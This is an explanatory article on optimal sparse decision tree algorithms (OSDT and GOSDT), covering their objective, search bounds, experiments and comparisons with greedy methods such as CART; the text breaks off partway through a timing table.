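# Optimal sparse decision trees from Cynthia Rudin's lab: OSDT, GOSDT and their successors

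## Small decision trees and the case for finding the best one

A decision tree is a predictive model made of branching yes/no questions. A case starts at the top question, called the root, and follows the branch for each answer until it reaches a leaf, which holds a prediction. In the lecture slides *Optimization of Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gives a toy example of a tree that predicts traffic. The first question is whether it is raining. On rainy days the next question is about road construction. On dry days it is about rush hour, followed by questions about construction and whether it is Friday. The tree has only six leaves, and anyone can easily follow a prediction by hand.

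A sparse decision tree is one with few leaves. Rudin's group at Duke and Margo Seltzer's at the University of British Columbia have published algorithms that find the best sparse tree for a dataset and prove that no other tree beats it. OSDT (Optimal Sparse Decision Trees) came out in 2019, and GOSDT, its "generalized and scalable" successor, came out in 2020.

"Best" needs a definition. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, the paper that introduced OSDT, score a tree by a regularized objective, and lower is better:

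R = (share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of leaves)

Training cases are the past cases, with known outcomes, from which the algorithm builds the tree. The user chooses the leaf penalty, λ. Rudin (2018) explains in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that choosing λ = 0.01 means the user would give up one percentage point of training accuracy to make the model one term smaller. An extra leaf is therefore worth adding only if it cuts the training error by at least one percentage point.

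The penalty makes trees easier to read, since people can hold only a handful of items in mind at once. It is also meant to limit overfitting, because a large enough tree can memorize its training cases and then do badly on new ones. Hu and colleagues cite the Occam's razor bound, a standard result in learning theory, which shows that a small model with low training error has a low upper bound on its expected error on new cases.

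### Greedy growing

Most tree software grows the tree from the top down, without minimizing R or any other score for the whole tree. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) traces this approach to AID, a 1963 program for regression, and names CART (1984) and C4.5 (1993) among its most popular descendants.

The procedure starts with all the training cases at the root. For each feature, the program splits the cases by that feature and measures how mixed the outcomes are on each side. It keeps the feature that leaves the purest groups, then repeats this within each group until a stopping rule applies, such as a minimum number of cases per leaf. Afterwards it may prune branches that contribute little. CART measures mixture with Gini impurity, which is 2p(1 − p) for a group with a share p of positive cases. C4.5 uses entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). Both are zero when all the cases in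 a group have the same outcome and largest when the outcomes are evenly split.

This procedure is greedy, meaning that each step takes the split that looks best at that moment and no later step revises it. It is also fast. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) note in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* that the running time of greedy methods rises only in proportion to the number of cases and the number of features. But a bad split near the root stays there, and Hu and colleagues warn that many further splits can go toward undoing it.

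### Sixteen cases

A dataset of 16 cases with three yes/no features, written as 1 and 0, shows the failure in full. The label is x1 XOR x2 ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1. The third feature, x3, is not part of the rule but matches the label in three of every four cases.

| x1 | x2 | Label | Cases with x3 = 0 | Cases with x3 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
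| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Without a split, a single leaf gets half the cases wrong. Splitting on x1 does not help, because each side has four cases with label 1 and four with label 0. Gini impurity stays at 0.5, entropy at its maximum, and the error at 8 out of 16. By symmetry, x2 looks just as useless. Splitting on x3 puts six cases of one label and two of the other on each side. This lowers Gini impurity to 0.375 and the error to 4 out of 16, so a greedy program chooses x3.

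The next step depends on the stopping rule. Babbar and colleagues describe a sparse greedy method that splits only when accuracy rises by more than λ. Within the group x3 = 1, splitting on x1 makes two groups of four, each with three cases of label 1 and one of label 0, so accuracy does not improve. The same is true of x2, and of both features in the group x3 = 0, so the method stops at two leaves. A program that keeps splitting even without a gain in accuracy will use x1 and then x2 below x3, and end with eight pure leaves. Pruning does not fix that tree, because it works upward from the leaves and the mistake is at the root. With λ = 0.02, merging any two sibling leaves at the bottom would lower the penalty by 0.02 but raise the error by 0.0625.

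| Tree | Leaves | Errors out of 16 | R at λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single leaf | 1 | 8 | 0.52 |
| x1 alone, or x2 alone | 2 | 8 | 0.54 |
| x3 alone (greedy, stops) | 2 | 4 | 0.29 |
| x3, then x1, then x2 (greedy, continues) | 8 | 0 | 0.16 |
| x1, then x2 | 4 | 0 | 0.08 |

The four-leaf tree on x1 and x2 makes no errors and scores 0.08. No tree can score lower, and for data this small the proof is short. Any tree with four or more leaves has a penalty of at least 4 × 0.02 = 0.08. Any tree with fewer than four leaves makes at least four errors here, so it scores at least 0.25 before any penalty.

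Which tree is best depends on λ. The four-leaf tree has two more leaves than the greedy x3 tree and 0.25 less error, a reduction of 0.125 per added leaf. If λ is between 0.125 and 0.25, that reduction is too small to justify the extra leaves, and the two-leaf greedy tree is best.

XOR is a standard example of a problem on which greedy methods fail. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) includes a theorem that, on XOR-style data, a greedy algorithm maximizing the immediate reduction in error puts a noise feature at the root instead of either of the two features that matter. *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) considers the XOR of two features among n. The best tree still has four leaves, but a greedy method that chooses splits by correlation with the label may grow a tree of size exponential in n before it does any better than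 guessing. Ranking features by their influence on the label would find the four-leaf tree, so the failure is partly due to the splitting criterion.

On ordinary data, Babbar and colleagues cite comparisons by other groups that found an average accuracy gap of 1 to 2 percentage points between greedy and optimal trees, with gaps as large as 10 points on some datasets. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2021 survey by Rudin, Chen and colleagues, gives an example with a larger-than-average gap. On Monk 2, a classic benchmark, CART produced a tree with 16 leaves that was right on 75.7% of training cases and 69.4% of test cases. GOSDT's tree had only 9 leaves and was right on 81.1% and 73.2%, respectively.

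### Why not try every tree?

With three features one can list the candidates by hand. The number of trees grows so quickly that this soon becomes hopeless, and the count is easy to work out. Let N(d, p) be the number of trees of depth at most d on p yes/no features, where depth is the largest number of questions on any path. Such a tree is either a single leaf or a root question with a smaller tree on each branch. There are p choices for the root. Asking the same question again further down would be pointless, since every case on a branch has already given the same answer, so each smaller tree has p − 1 features to draw on and depth at most d − 1. The choices on the two branches are independent, which gives a square:

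N(d, p) = 1 + p · N(d − 1, p − 1)², with N(0, p) = 1

With 20 features, there are 21 possible trees if the maximum depth is 1, then 8,001 if it is 2, 941,192,001 if it is 3, and about 8.4 × 10^18 if it is 4. A computer that scored a billion trees a second would need about 265 years to score all the trees for a maximum depth of 4. For a maximum depth of 5, there are about 2.6 × 10^38 trees.

Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, a later paper from the same lab, give the figure of 8.4 × 10^18, which is large enough to rule out brute force, and credit it to the 2019 work. The table in Hu and colleagues' paper mistakenly gives 9.2 × 10^28. The table matches the recurrence through depth 3, except that it leaves out the single-leaf tree. But the formula behind it allows n splits on one level to create 2^n places for splits on the next, when they create only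 2n new leaves. The two are equal for n = 1 and n = 2, but at depth 4 n can reach 3 or 4, and the formula then overcounts by ten orders of magnitude.

A better method might still avoid the enumeration, but it is unlikely to be fast on every input. Hyafil and Rivest (1976) proved in *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete* that it is NP-complete to construct a binary tree that identifies an unknown object with as few tests as possible. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in time polynomial in the size of the input, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Finding an optimal sparse tree is hard in the same sense. This hardness concerns worst cases, however, and Rudin argues that instances of useful size can still be solved in practice by combining theory with careful engineering.

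Researchers had tried to find optimal trees before 2019. Starting in the early 1990s, Kristin Bennett and later researchers wrote tree-building as a mathematical program and used general-purpose optimization software to solve it. According to Hu and colleagues, this approach tended not to scale to datasets of realistic size unless the researchers restricted the shape of the tree. In 2007, Siegfried Nijssen and Elisa Fromont published DL8, which assembled trees from the bottom up out of all possible leaves. They warned that it could run out of memory.

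The lab started with CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), from *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), by Elaine Angelino with Rudin, Seltzer and others. A rule list is a chain of if-then-else statements, equivalent to a tree that grows on one side only. CORELS minimized the same kind of objective, error plus a penalty for each rule. On datasets with thousands of cases, it generally found the best list in seconds and proved it optimal within about 10 minutes. The search space for trees is much larger. With 20 features, there are about 1.9 billion lists of up to four rules with at most two conditions each, compared with the 8.4 × 10^18 trees of depth up to four.

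### The argument for optimality

This work rests on an argument that Rudin and colleagues have made in several places, starting from the premise that high-stakes decisions should rely on models people can check. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk that a person will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain at least one error, and a defendant has little chance of finding it when the formula is secret.

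People usually deal with a black box, a model too complicated or too secret to inspect, by fitting a second, simpler model to "explain" it. Rudin rejects this for high-stakes uses. An explanation that matched the original everywhere would make the original unnecessary, and one that does not match is wrong about some cases. A small tree can be read directly, so it needs no second model. Rudin and colleagues caution that a readable model lets people decide whether to trust it, and they may well decide not to.

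The next premise is that people will give up black boxes only for models that are as accurate. The lab's papers seldom state this outright, but much of their case depends on it. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, sets the goal for high-stakes work as an interpretable model that matches the black box's accuracy. Rudin holds that this is usually possible for tabular data, where each column (age, number of prior offences) means something by itself. On records from Broward County, Florida, a CORELS list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences was about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin has also suggested a legal rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, would bar organizations from deploying a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Such a rule can have an effect only if somebody can find that model. Hu and colleagues make the related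 point that people cannot switch to interpretable models until the tools for building them exist.

A greedy tree may be less accurate than the best tree of its size, or far larger than its accuracy requires. Rudin speaks of 200 logical conditions where 5 would do. Rudin and colleagues write that there is "no way to determine how large the gap is" between the tree an analyst has and the best one available. An analyst who gets a poor result from CART therefore cannot tell whether small trees are unsuited to the problem or CART failed to find a good one, and may wrongly conclude that the problem needs a more complicated model.

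If a tree provably has the lowest R for its dataset, features and λ, any remaining weakness must come from those choices and not from the search, so the analyst has good reason to change them or try another kind of model. In the 16-case example, the greedy program that stops at x3 produces a two-leaf tree with 75% accuracy, which looks respectable for a small model. Its R is 0.29, and without the proven minimum of 0.08, the analyst would not know that 0.21 of it is avoidable.

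## OSDT in 2019: proving that no better tree exists

A few lines of arithmetic proved that no tree for the 16 cases scores below 0.08. OSDT produces the same kind of proof by computer for datasets with thousands of cases. It uses branch and bound, a search that discards a whole family of trees once a lower bound shows that none of them can beat the best tree found so far.

### The search

Hu and colleagues store a tree as the set of its leaves. Each leaf is a list of conditions, such as "x1 = 0 and x2 = 1", and predicts the more common label among the training cases that meet them. The set does not include the order of the questions. Asking about x1 and then x2 gives the same four leaves as asking about x2 and then x1, so the program evaluates only one of the two trees.

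Each leaf is also marked as kept or open. A kept leaf stays unchanged in every larger tree grown from this one, while an open leaf must still be split. The same tree can therefore enter the search several times, with different leaves kept.

The program maintains a queue of such trees and a record of the best score so far. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer's public code, *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees (OSDT)*, sets that record to the score of a CART tree at the start, unless the user turns this off. It then repeats three steps:

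1. Take a tree from the queue and compute a lower bound on the score of everything that could grow from it. If the bound is no lower than the best score so far, discard the tree and its whole family.
2. Otherwise compute the tree's own R, and record it if it is the new best.
3. Split every open leaf, trying every combination of features. For each result, try every way of marking the new leaves as kept or open, and add to the queue the versions that the bounds do not already rule out.

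When the queue is empty, the program has either scored each possible tree or discarded it as part of a family that cannot contain anything better than the best tree found, so that tree is optimal. A user who stops early still gets the best tree so far. The difference between its score and the lowest bound left in the queue, called the optimality gap, limits how much better any other tree could be.

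The order of the queue affects only speed and memory use. Hu and colleagues got the best results with curiosity, a measure from CORELS that divides a tree's lower bound by the share of cases in its kept leaves. It favours trees with a low bound and many cases in those leaves. Using it halved the running time and cut memory use to a quarter, compared with taking the tree with the lowest R first.

### The bounds

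The basic bound counts only the costs that a family of trees can no longer avoid:

b = (share of training cases that the kept leaves misclassify) + λ × (number of leaves)

Further growth doesn't change the errors in the kept leaves and can only increase the number of leaves, so every tree in the family has an R of at least b. Hu and colleagues call this the hierarchical lower bound. It is optimistic because it is calculated as if later splits will classify every case in the open leaves correctly.

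Two refinements make it much stronger. The one-step lookahead relies on any larger tree having at least one more leaf. If b + λ reaches the best score, the program can drop all the larger trees, even though b alone would not rule them out. The equivalent points bound covers cases that have identical features but different labels. Every tree sends such cases to the same leaf, so it must misclassify at least the minority among them. The program adds these unavoidable errors in the open leaves to b.

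The remaining bounds follow from the leaf penalty. Suppose a share s of the training cases reaches a question. A single leaf in place of that question and everything below it would get at most half of those cases wrong, so the question can reduce the error by at most s/2. It also adds at least λ to the penalty. Every question in an optimal tree must therefore receive at least a share 2λ of the training cases.

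Each leaf must also classify at least a fraction λ of the data correctly. Otherwise, merging it with its sibling and using the sibling's prediction would lower accuracy by less than λ and the penalty by λ. With λ = 0.005 and the 7,215 people in the COMPAS data, at least 73 people must reach every question, and every leaf must classify at least 37 people correctly.

Under a related rule, if a split raises accuracy by less than λ, the program must split at least one of the two new leaves again, because an optimal tree cannot end with that split. A sparse greedy program stops there, which is why it fails to learn XOR.

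Finally, an optimal tree's leaf penalty cannot exceed R, the best score found so far, so the tree has at most R/λ leaves. This limit falls as the search finds better trees.

In the 16-case example with λ = 0.02, once the program has found the tree that scores 0.08, no optimal tree can have more than 0.08/0.02 = 4 leaves. The rest of the proof considers what could sit at the root:

- A single leaf scores 0.52.
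- If the root splits on x3 and the program keeps one of the two leaves, that leaf gets 2 of the 16 cases wrong. The bound is 0.125 + 0.04 = 0.165.
- If the root splits on x1 or x2 and the program keeps one leaf, that leaf gets 4 cases wrong. The bound is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.
- If the program keeps neither leaf, it must split both. The tree then has at least four leaves, and the penalty alone is 0.08.

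No tree beats 0.08, so the search ends. The earlier recurrence gives 244 different trees for three features, and these four lines cover them all. The equivalent points bound doesn't help here, because cases with the same features always have the same label.

### What the experiments showed

Hu and colleagues tested OSDT on seven datasets. Five are standard benchmarks, namely Tic-Tac-Toe, Car Evaluation and the three artificial Monk problems. The sixth is the recidivism data that the news organization ProPublica gathered on COMPAS, used here to predict who will be arrested within two years of release. The seventh, from the credit-scoring company FICO, is used to predict who will default on a loan.

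The baselines were CART and BinOCT, a 2019 method by Sicco Verwer and Yingqian Zhang that, like Bennett's, relies on mathematical programming. BinOCT considers only complete trees, in which every path has the same length. This makes its problem far smaller, because only one of the 429 possible shapes for a tree with eight leaves is complete. OSDT and BinOCT each had 30 minutes, with OSDT running on one processor thread and BinOCT on eight.

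On most of the datasets, the best OSDT tree had higher training accuracy than every CART and BinOCT tree. The advantage over CART is partly by design, since a search that starts from CART's score can never end with a worse R. The margins were often small, and Hu and colleagues report that the baselines were often optimal or close to it.

The difference was larger on Monk1, where OSDT's tree was 100% accurate and BinOCT's was 91% accurate, with two useless splits that BinOCT needed to complete the shape. When Hu and colleagues added a leaf penalty to BinOCT, it produced the same tree as OSDT but was still running after an hour. OSDT found the tree and proved it optimal in 3.4 seconds.

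On the COMPAS data with λ = 0.005, the optimal tree used four of the 12 yes/no features and classified 66.90% of people correctly. The proof shows that a better search would not improve on this tree.

The supplement includes an ablation, an experiment that removes one bound at a time, on the same data:

| Version of OSDT | Total time (seconds) | Time to reach the best tree (seconds) | Trees evaluated |
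|---|---|---|---|
| All bounds | 14.7 | 1.0 | 232,402 |
| Without the 2λ rule for nodes | 17.1 | 1.1 | 279,763 |
| Without the λ rule for splits | 30.2 | 1.1 | 546,402 |
| Without the λ rule for leaves | 31.8 | 1.2 | 475,691 |
| Without one-step lookahead | 31,721 | 187 | 284,651,888 |
| Without equivalent points | over 12,475 (ran out of memory) | not reached | over 77 million |

With all the bounds in place, OSDT found the best tree after one second and took nearly 14 more to prove it was the best. Two of the bounds made the most difference. The run took almost nine hours without the lookahead bound, and it filled 64 GB of memory and never finished without the equivalent points bound. The equivalent points bound probably matters so much because many people in the data share a profile, since twelve yes/no features give at most 4,096 profiles for 7,215 people. No tree can separate people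 with the same profile who were arrested again from those who were not.

### The reviewers' objections

Three anonymous reviewers assessed Hu and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One objected that the method handles only binary features, whereas real data usually mix binary, categorical and numerical ones. GOSDT addressed that problem a year later. The same reviewer doubted that the method would scale unless it could run on many machines, because they did not expect a realistic dataset to fit on a single computer.

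The doubt about scaling was justified, though storing the data was not the main obstacle. In *MurTree*, a paper on a competing optimal-tree algorithm, Demirović, Lukina and colleagues (2020) ran OSDT on trees of depth four with a ten-minute limit. OSDT timed out on most of their benchmarks unless λ was fairly high. This is consistent with OSDT's bounds, most of which weaken as λ shrinks. On the datasets from the OSDT paper, MurTree took seconds where OSDT could take minutes or time out.

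MurTree's running time rose roughly in proportion to the number of cases. Increasing the tree depth from four to five raised it much more, often by a factor of ten or more.

Another reviewer made the more basic objection that the paper was mainly about training accuracy, while its practical value depended on whether improving it led to better predictions on new cases. The reviewer found the test results in the supplement less conclusive than the training results.

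### Do optimal trees predict new cases better?

Sceptics have long doubted that an optimal tree predicts better on new data. In 1995 the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued that a more exhaustive search is more likely to find chance patterns in the training data. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) likewise points out that an optimal tree is optimal only for its training data.

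Hu and colleagues reply with the Occam's razor bound. If an algorithm chooses among K possible trees using n training cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ every one of those trees satisfies

expected error on new cases ≤ training error + √(ln(K/δ) / 2n)

For a given limit on size, K and n are fixed, so the tree with the lowest training error also has the lowest upper bound on its expected error. But the bound can be loose. Twelve features allow about 4.5 billion trees of depth up to three, counting the choice of prediction in each leaf. With 7,215 cases and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.042, so the bound is 4.2 percentage points above the training error. A tree that leads by one or two points in training might therefore have no lead in expected error.

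Hu and colleagues write that, for trees with the same number of leaves, higher training accuracy tends to bring higher test accuracy, but not always. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. On Car Evaluation, OSDT was more accurate than the other methods on both the training and test data. On some other datasets, all the methods did equally well, but OSDT also proved that no tree of that size could fit the training data better.

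More recent theory also supports optimal trees. *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees* (2026) proves that trees with the lowest training error reach the minimax optimal rate for a class of functions, so no other method can guarantee that its worst-case error over that class falls faster as the data grow. The proof does not establish how far an optimal tree will beat CART on a dataset of a given size, which has to be measured by experiment.

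The average gap of 1 to 2 percentage points that Babbar and colleagues cite comes from two comparisons of accuracy on new cases. The two comparisons are not independent, since Emir Demirović of Delft University of Technology, who develops optimal-tree algorithms himself, co-wrote both.

In the older comparison, from the MurTree paper, Demirović and colleagues ran CART and MurTree on 84 datasets with the same yes/no features and trees of depth up to four. When MurTree's trees had to match CART's in depth and number of questions, the two performed about equally well on test data, even though MurTree's optimal trees fitted the training data better. MurTree did better on most datasets when smaller trees were also allowed, and consistently better when any size up to depth four was allowed.

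That last result is hard to trust as reported, because Demirović and colleagues chose each method's settings for the best accuracy on the same test folds that they then reported. This inflates the accuracy of both methods, probably MurTree's more, because they chose from 20 combinations of depth and size for MurTree and only four depths for CART.

*Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* is the stronger study. It covers 109 datasets with between 250 and 100,000 cases and tunes both methods by cross-validation on the training data alone. With the same depth limit for both, optimal trees were more accurate on new cases by 1.3 percentage points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five, all statistically significant differences. On 92 datasets with the original numerical features, the gaps were similar (1.2 points at depth three and 1.4 at depth four) but not statistically significant.

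The depth limit matters a great deal. Without one, CART was marginally more accurate than optimal trees of depth five, though its trees were five times larger. Differences in depth limits explain much of the earlier disagreement. Papers that proposed optimal methods usually held CART to the same depth and found it worse. A 2021 comparison that found CART better let it grow to depth 30, while the penalty used for GOSDT kept its trees to an average of at most 3.4 leaves on every dataset.

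An optimal tree may be larger than a greedy tree with the same depth limit, because it may use more of the leaves that the limit allows. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* therefore also compares test error at each number of leaves from one to 16, and finds that optimal trees have significantly lower error on average. This is the most relevant result for someone who needs a tree small enough to read, but there is less reason to use an optimal tree if only accuracy matters.

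The same study tests Dietterich's worry. Without tuning, optimal trees did overfit small datasets and predicted new cases worse than CART trees of the same depth. Tuning their size fixed this. On artificial data with randomly flipped labels, tuned optimal trees were consistently more accurate than CART. Even with 10,000 training cases from an electricity dataset, the optimal tree had eight leaves and CART's had over a hundred, though the two methods were about equally accurate.

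Newer comparisons mostly agree. *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (2025), which Demirović also co-wrote, introduced an algorithm called ConTree and reports test accuracy for trees of depth three on numerical data. ConTree had the best result on 12 datasets and CART on none. On a dataset of dry beans, ConTree scored 86.8% and CART 77.6%, a gap well above the usual average. On one about auction bidding, the scores were 99.3% and 98.4%. *Optimal hypersurface decision trees* (2025), which proposes a different kind of tree, also found that ConTree predicted new cases much better than CART at the same depth, though ConTree's trees were typically larger. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, reports gains of a few percentage points, but it relies partly on the two Delft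 comparisons and so adds little new evidence.

The advantage does not carry over to large collections of trees. *Boosting Revisited* (2025) replaced CART with optimal trees inside boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small trees. The optimal trees were often ahead after the first few rounds, but the finished model was often less accurate than one made of CART trees. The paper conjectures that optimal trees are too similar, so each new one corrects fewer of the others' mistakes.

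## GOSDT in 2020: shared subproblems, numerical features and other objectives

OSDT keeps whole trees in its queue, so it repeats work whenever two trees share a part. Suppose two trees both split first on x1 and differ only on the branch x1 = 1. The best way to finish the branch x1 = 0 is the same for both, but OSDT looks for it twice. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) introduced GOSDT, which removes this repetition by searching over parts of trees. GOSDT also handles numerical features without losing accuracy and can optimize measures other than the error rate. Rudin and Seltzer co-wrote both this paper and the OSDT paper.

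### Searching over subproblems

The regularized objective is a sum over leaves. Each leaf adds λ plus its own errors, counted as a share of all the training cases. Once the root question has divided the cases, the best subtree on one side therefore has no bearing on the best subtree on the other. For any set of cases s, the lowest possible cost R* is

R*(s) = the smaller of λ + e(s) and, over all features j, the lowest R*(s with j = 0) + R*(s with j = 1)

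where e(s) is the share of all training cases that a single leaf for s would get wrong. (The formula in the main text of the paper leaves out the single-leaf option, but the appendix includes it.) Solving each subproblem once and reusing the answer is called dynamic programming.

There are far fewer subproblems than trees. With 20 yes/no features, there are about 8.4 × 10^18 trees of depth up to four, but the paths through them can impose only 87,441 different sets of conditions.

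DL8.5, a 2020 successor to DL8 by Siegfried Nijssen and two colleagues, also uses dynamic programming. It identifies a subproblem by its conditions, while GOSDT uses the support set, which is the set of training cases that meet those conditions. In the COMPAS data, for example, "under 21" and "under 46 and under 21" pick out the same people. According to Lin and colleagues, DL8.5 would process these as two subproblems, while GOSDT solves one and uses the answer for both.

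GOSDT stores a support set as a bit string with one bit for each distinct combination of feature values in the data. Cases with identical features share a bit, so adding more such cases does not lengthen the string.

This labelling works because GOSDT has no depth limit, so the set of cases alone determines the best subtree. With a depth limit, the best subtree also depends on how many more levels of splits are allowed. ConTree, the 2025 algorithm for numerical data, therefore stores each solution under both the set of cases and the remaining depth.

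### Closing in on the optimum

GOSDT keeps its subproblems in a dependency graph, which links each one to the smaller subproblems that its possible splits create. A subproblem can have several parents, because different questions can lead to the same cases. Each one carries two bounds on R*, which start at:

- lower bound = λ + the unavoidable errors that OSDT's equivalent points bound counts
- upper bound = λ + the errors of a single leaf

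If the upper bound is at most 2λ, splitting cannot help, since two leaves already cost 2λ. The same is true if the bounds are no more than λ apart, because a split costs at least one extra λ and cannot save more than the difference. GOSDT closes such subproblems immediately. A priority queue holds the rest, and the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Take a subproblem from the queue, and skip it if its bounds are already equal.
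2. For each feature, find or create the two subproblems that the split produces, and add up their bounds. Use the best totals to update the bounds of the subproblem itself.
3. If either bound has changed, move the parents to the front of the queue, so that they recompute their own bounds before any new subproblem is opened.
4. Queue the two sides of every split that could still be the best one.

The search ends when the root's two bounds are equal. GOSDT then reads off the tree from the root down, choosing the cheapest option at each point. On the 16-case example with λ = 0.02, the root's bounds close in as follows:

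| After this step | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Start, with a single leaf | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Trying each feature at the root | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Solving both sides of x1 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Solving both sides of x2 and examining one side of x3 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Examining the other side of x3 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The upper bound of 0.29 is the score of the greedy tree on x3. Splitting on x2 below x1 gives pure leaves, so each side of x1 scores exactly 0.04 and the upper bound falls to 0.08. The remaining steps only raise the lower bound. GOSDT never finds the best subtree below x3. Each side of x3 would score 0.145 as a single leaf and at least 0.04 if split, so any tree with x3 at the root scores at least 0.08 and cannot improve on the upper bound.

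Lin and colleagues contrast this with DL8.5, which solves one subproblem completely before returning to the parent. GOSDT can drop a split as soon as the bounds allow, even before either side is solved.

As with OSDT, a user who stops early gets the best tree found so far and an optimality gap. In the example, someone who stopped after the third row would have the optimal tree but would know only that no other tree could beat it by more than 0.04. On harder data, an interrupted run can return a much worse tree. In *Branches*, Chaouki, Read and Bifet (2025) stopped GOSDT after five minutes on one version of Tic-Tac-Toe, and GOSDT's tree classified 79.2% of the training cases correctly. Within the same time, their own algorithm, also called Branches, found a larger tree that classified 92.8% correctly and had a better penalized score.

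### Numerical features

GOSDT accepts only yes/no features, so a numerical column such as age must be binarized first. Lin and colleagues put a threshold halfway between each pair of neighbouring values in the training data, so a column with 50 distinct values becomes 49 yes/no features. Nothing is lost, because any other threshold would divide the training cases in the same way as one of these.

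This makes the search much larger. The 23 columns of the FICO credit data become 1,407 features. The fullest version of the COMPAS data has 647 features, compared with the 12 hand-picked ones in the OSDT experiments. Going from 12 features to 647 raises the number of possible sets of up to three conditions from 2,049 to about 360 million.

Many of those sets describe the same people, or nobody at all, so support sets should help most here. For example, the splits "age at most 20" and "age at most 21" differ only in where they send the 21-year-olds. If no 21-year-old in the data has more than three prior offences, then adding the condition "more than three prior offences" selects the same cases under both splits, and GOSDT solves that subproblem once.

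Lin and colleagues also prove a bound for two trees that differ only in the root question. If the two questions send a share ω of the cases to different sides, then the trees that the search can still grow from them differ in their score R by at most ω + 2S, where S is the share of cases in leaves that are still open. CORELS and OSDT had a similar bound, but using it meant comparing trees in pairs, which could take more time than it saved. GOSDT makes no such comparisons. Neighbouring thresholds share many support sets, so an improved bound for one automatically improves the bounds for the other.

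Another rule discards some thresholds. Moving an age threshold from 18 to 20 moves the 19- and 20-year-olds from the older group to the younger one. This cannot raise the objective value of the older group's best subtree. If it doesn't raise the younger group's either, the threshold at 20 is at least as good as the one at 18, so the algorithm can discard 18.

To save computation, two other solvers, DL8.5 and BinOCT (the mathematical-programming method from the OSDT experiments), reduced the number of thresholds by bucketization, which sorts the cases by a feature and forbids any split between neighbours with the same label. This does no harm at the final split on a path, which gains nothing from such a threshold. But earlier splits also have to divide the cases into groups that later splits can separate well, and the best threshold for that may lie between two cases with the same label.

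Lin and colleagues prove by example that bucketization can lower the best achievable accuracy. On a two-dimensional dataset they constructed, the optimal tree was 93.5% accurate without bucketization and 92.2% with it. BinOCT, DL8.5 and GOSDT all found the same two values, so the loss comes from the preprocessing, not any one solver. A "proof of optimality" after bucketization therefore covers only trees that use the remaining thresholds.

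Hu, Chen and Allen (2026), in *Recursive Pricing and Incumbent Subtree Column Generation for Solving Optimal Classification Trees*, use a more careful reduction that looks for label changes again in each subset of cases that earlier splits produce. They show that this is safe for splits whose branches both end in leaves, but that it can still exclude the optimal tree when applied higher up.

The example proves only that a loss is possible. *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound*, the paper on ConTree, gives some idea of how large the loss typically is. With the same size limit, trees that could use every threshold were on average 0.7% more accurate on new cases than optimal trees built on coarsely binarized data.

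### Objectives other than accuracy

Accuracy is a poor guide when one outcome is rare. If 5% of cases are positive, a single leaf that always predicts "negative" is 95% accurate and finds none of them. Lin and colleagues extended the search to several alternatives, each with the same penalty per leaf:

- Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative cases. The single leaf above scores only 50%.
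- Weighted accuracy charges more for missing a positive case than for a false alarm.
- The F-score combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) with recall (the share of positive cases found).
- The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the share of positive–negative pairs in which the positive case gets the higher score, with ties counting as half. A partial version counts only the top of the ranking.

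Measures based on ranking seem expensive, since 7,215 people can form up to 13 million positive–negative pairs. But a tree gives every case in a leaf the same score, the share of positives in that leaf, so the program only has to rank the leaves. With the leaves sorted from the highest share to the lowest,

AUC = (1 / N⁺N⁻) × the sum over leaves i of nᵢ⁻ × (positives in all higher leaves + nᵢ⁺/2)

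where N⁺ and N⁻ count all the positive and negative cases, and nᵢ⁺ and nᵢ⁻ count those in leaf i. In the 16-case example, the tree on x3 has one leaf with six positives and two negatives and another with two positives and six negatives. Its AUC is (2 × 3 + 6 × 7)/64 = 0.75, which takes two terms instead of 64 comparisons.

Balanced and weighted accuracy give each error a fixed penalty, so the total is still a sum over leaves and the fast dynamic program applies. The F-score and AUC are not sums over leaves. With the F-score, the best prediction for one leaf can depend on the predictions in the others. Lin and colleagues simplified the problem by predicting "positive" in a leaf only when its positives, multiplied by a fixed weight, outnumber its negatives. The guarantee for the F-score therefore covers only trees labelled by this rule.

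For these non-additive measures they used PyGOSDT, a slower Python variant that is closer to OSDT. They tested it on FourClass, a simulated two-dimensional dataset, with a 30-minute limit and λ = 0.01. Different objectives produced different trees. The tree for partial AUC did as well as the one for full AUC at the top of the ranking, and was smaller because it did not have to perform as well further down.

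### Is GOSDT several orders of magnitude faster?

The abstract of the GOSDT paper promises a speed-up of "several orders of magnitude" over the state of the art. The main evidence is a set of timing experiments on four datasets, with a limit of five minutes per run:

| Dataset | Cases | Yes/no features |
|---|---|---|
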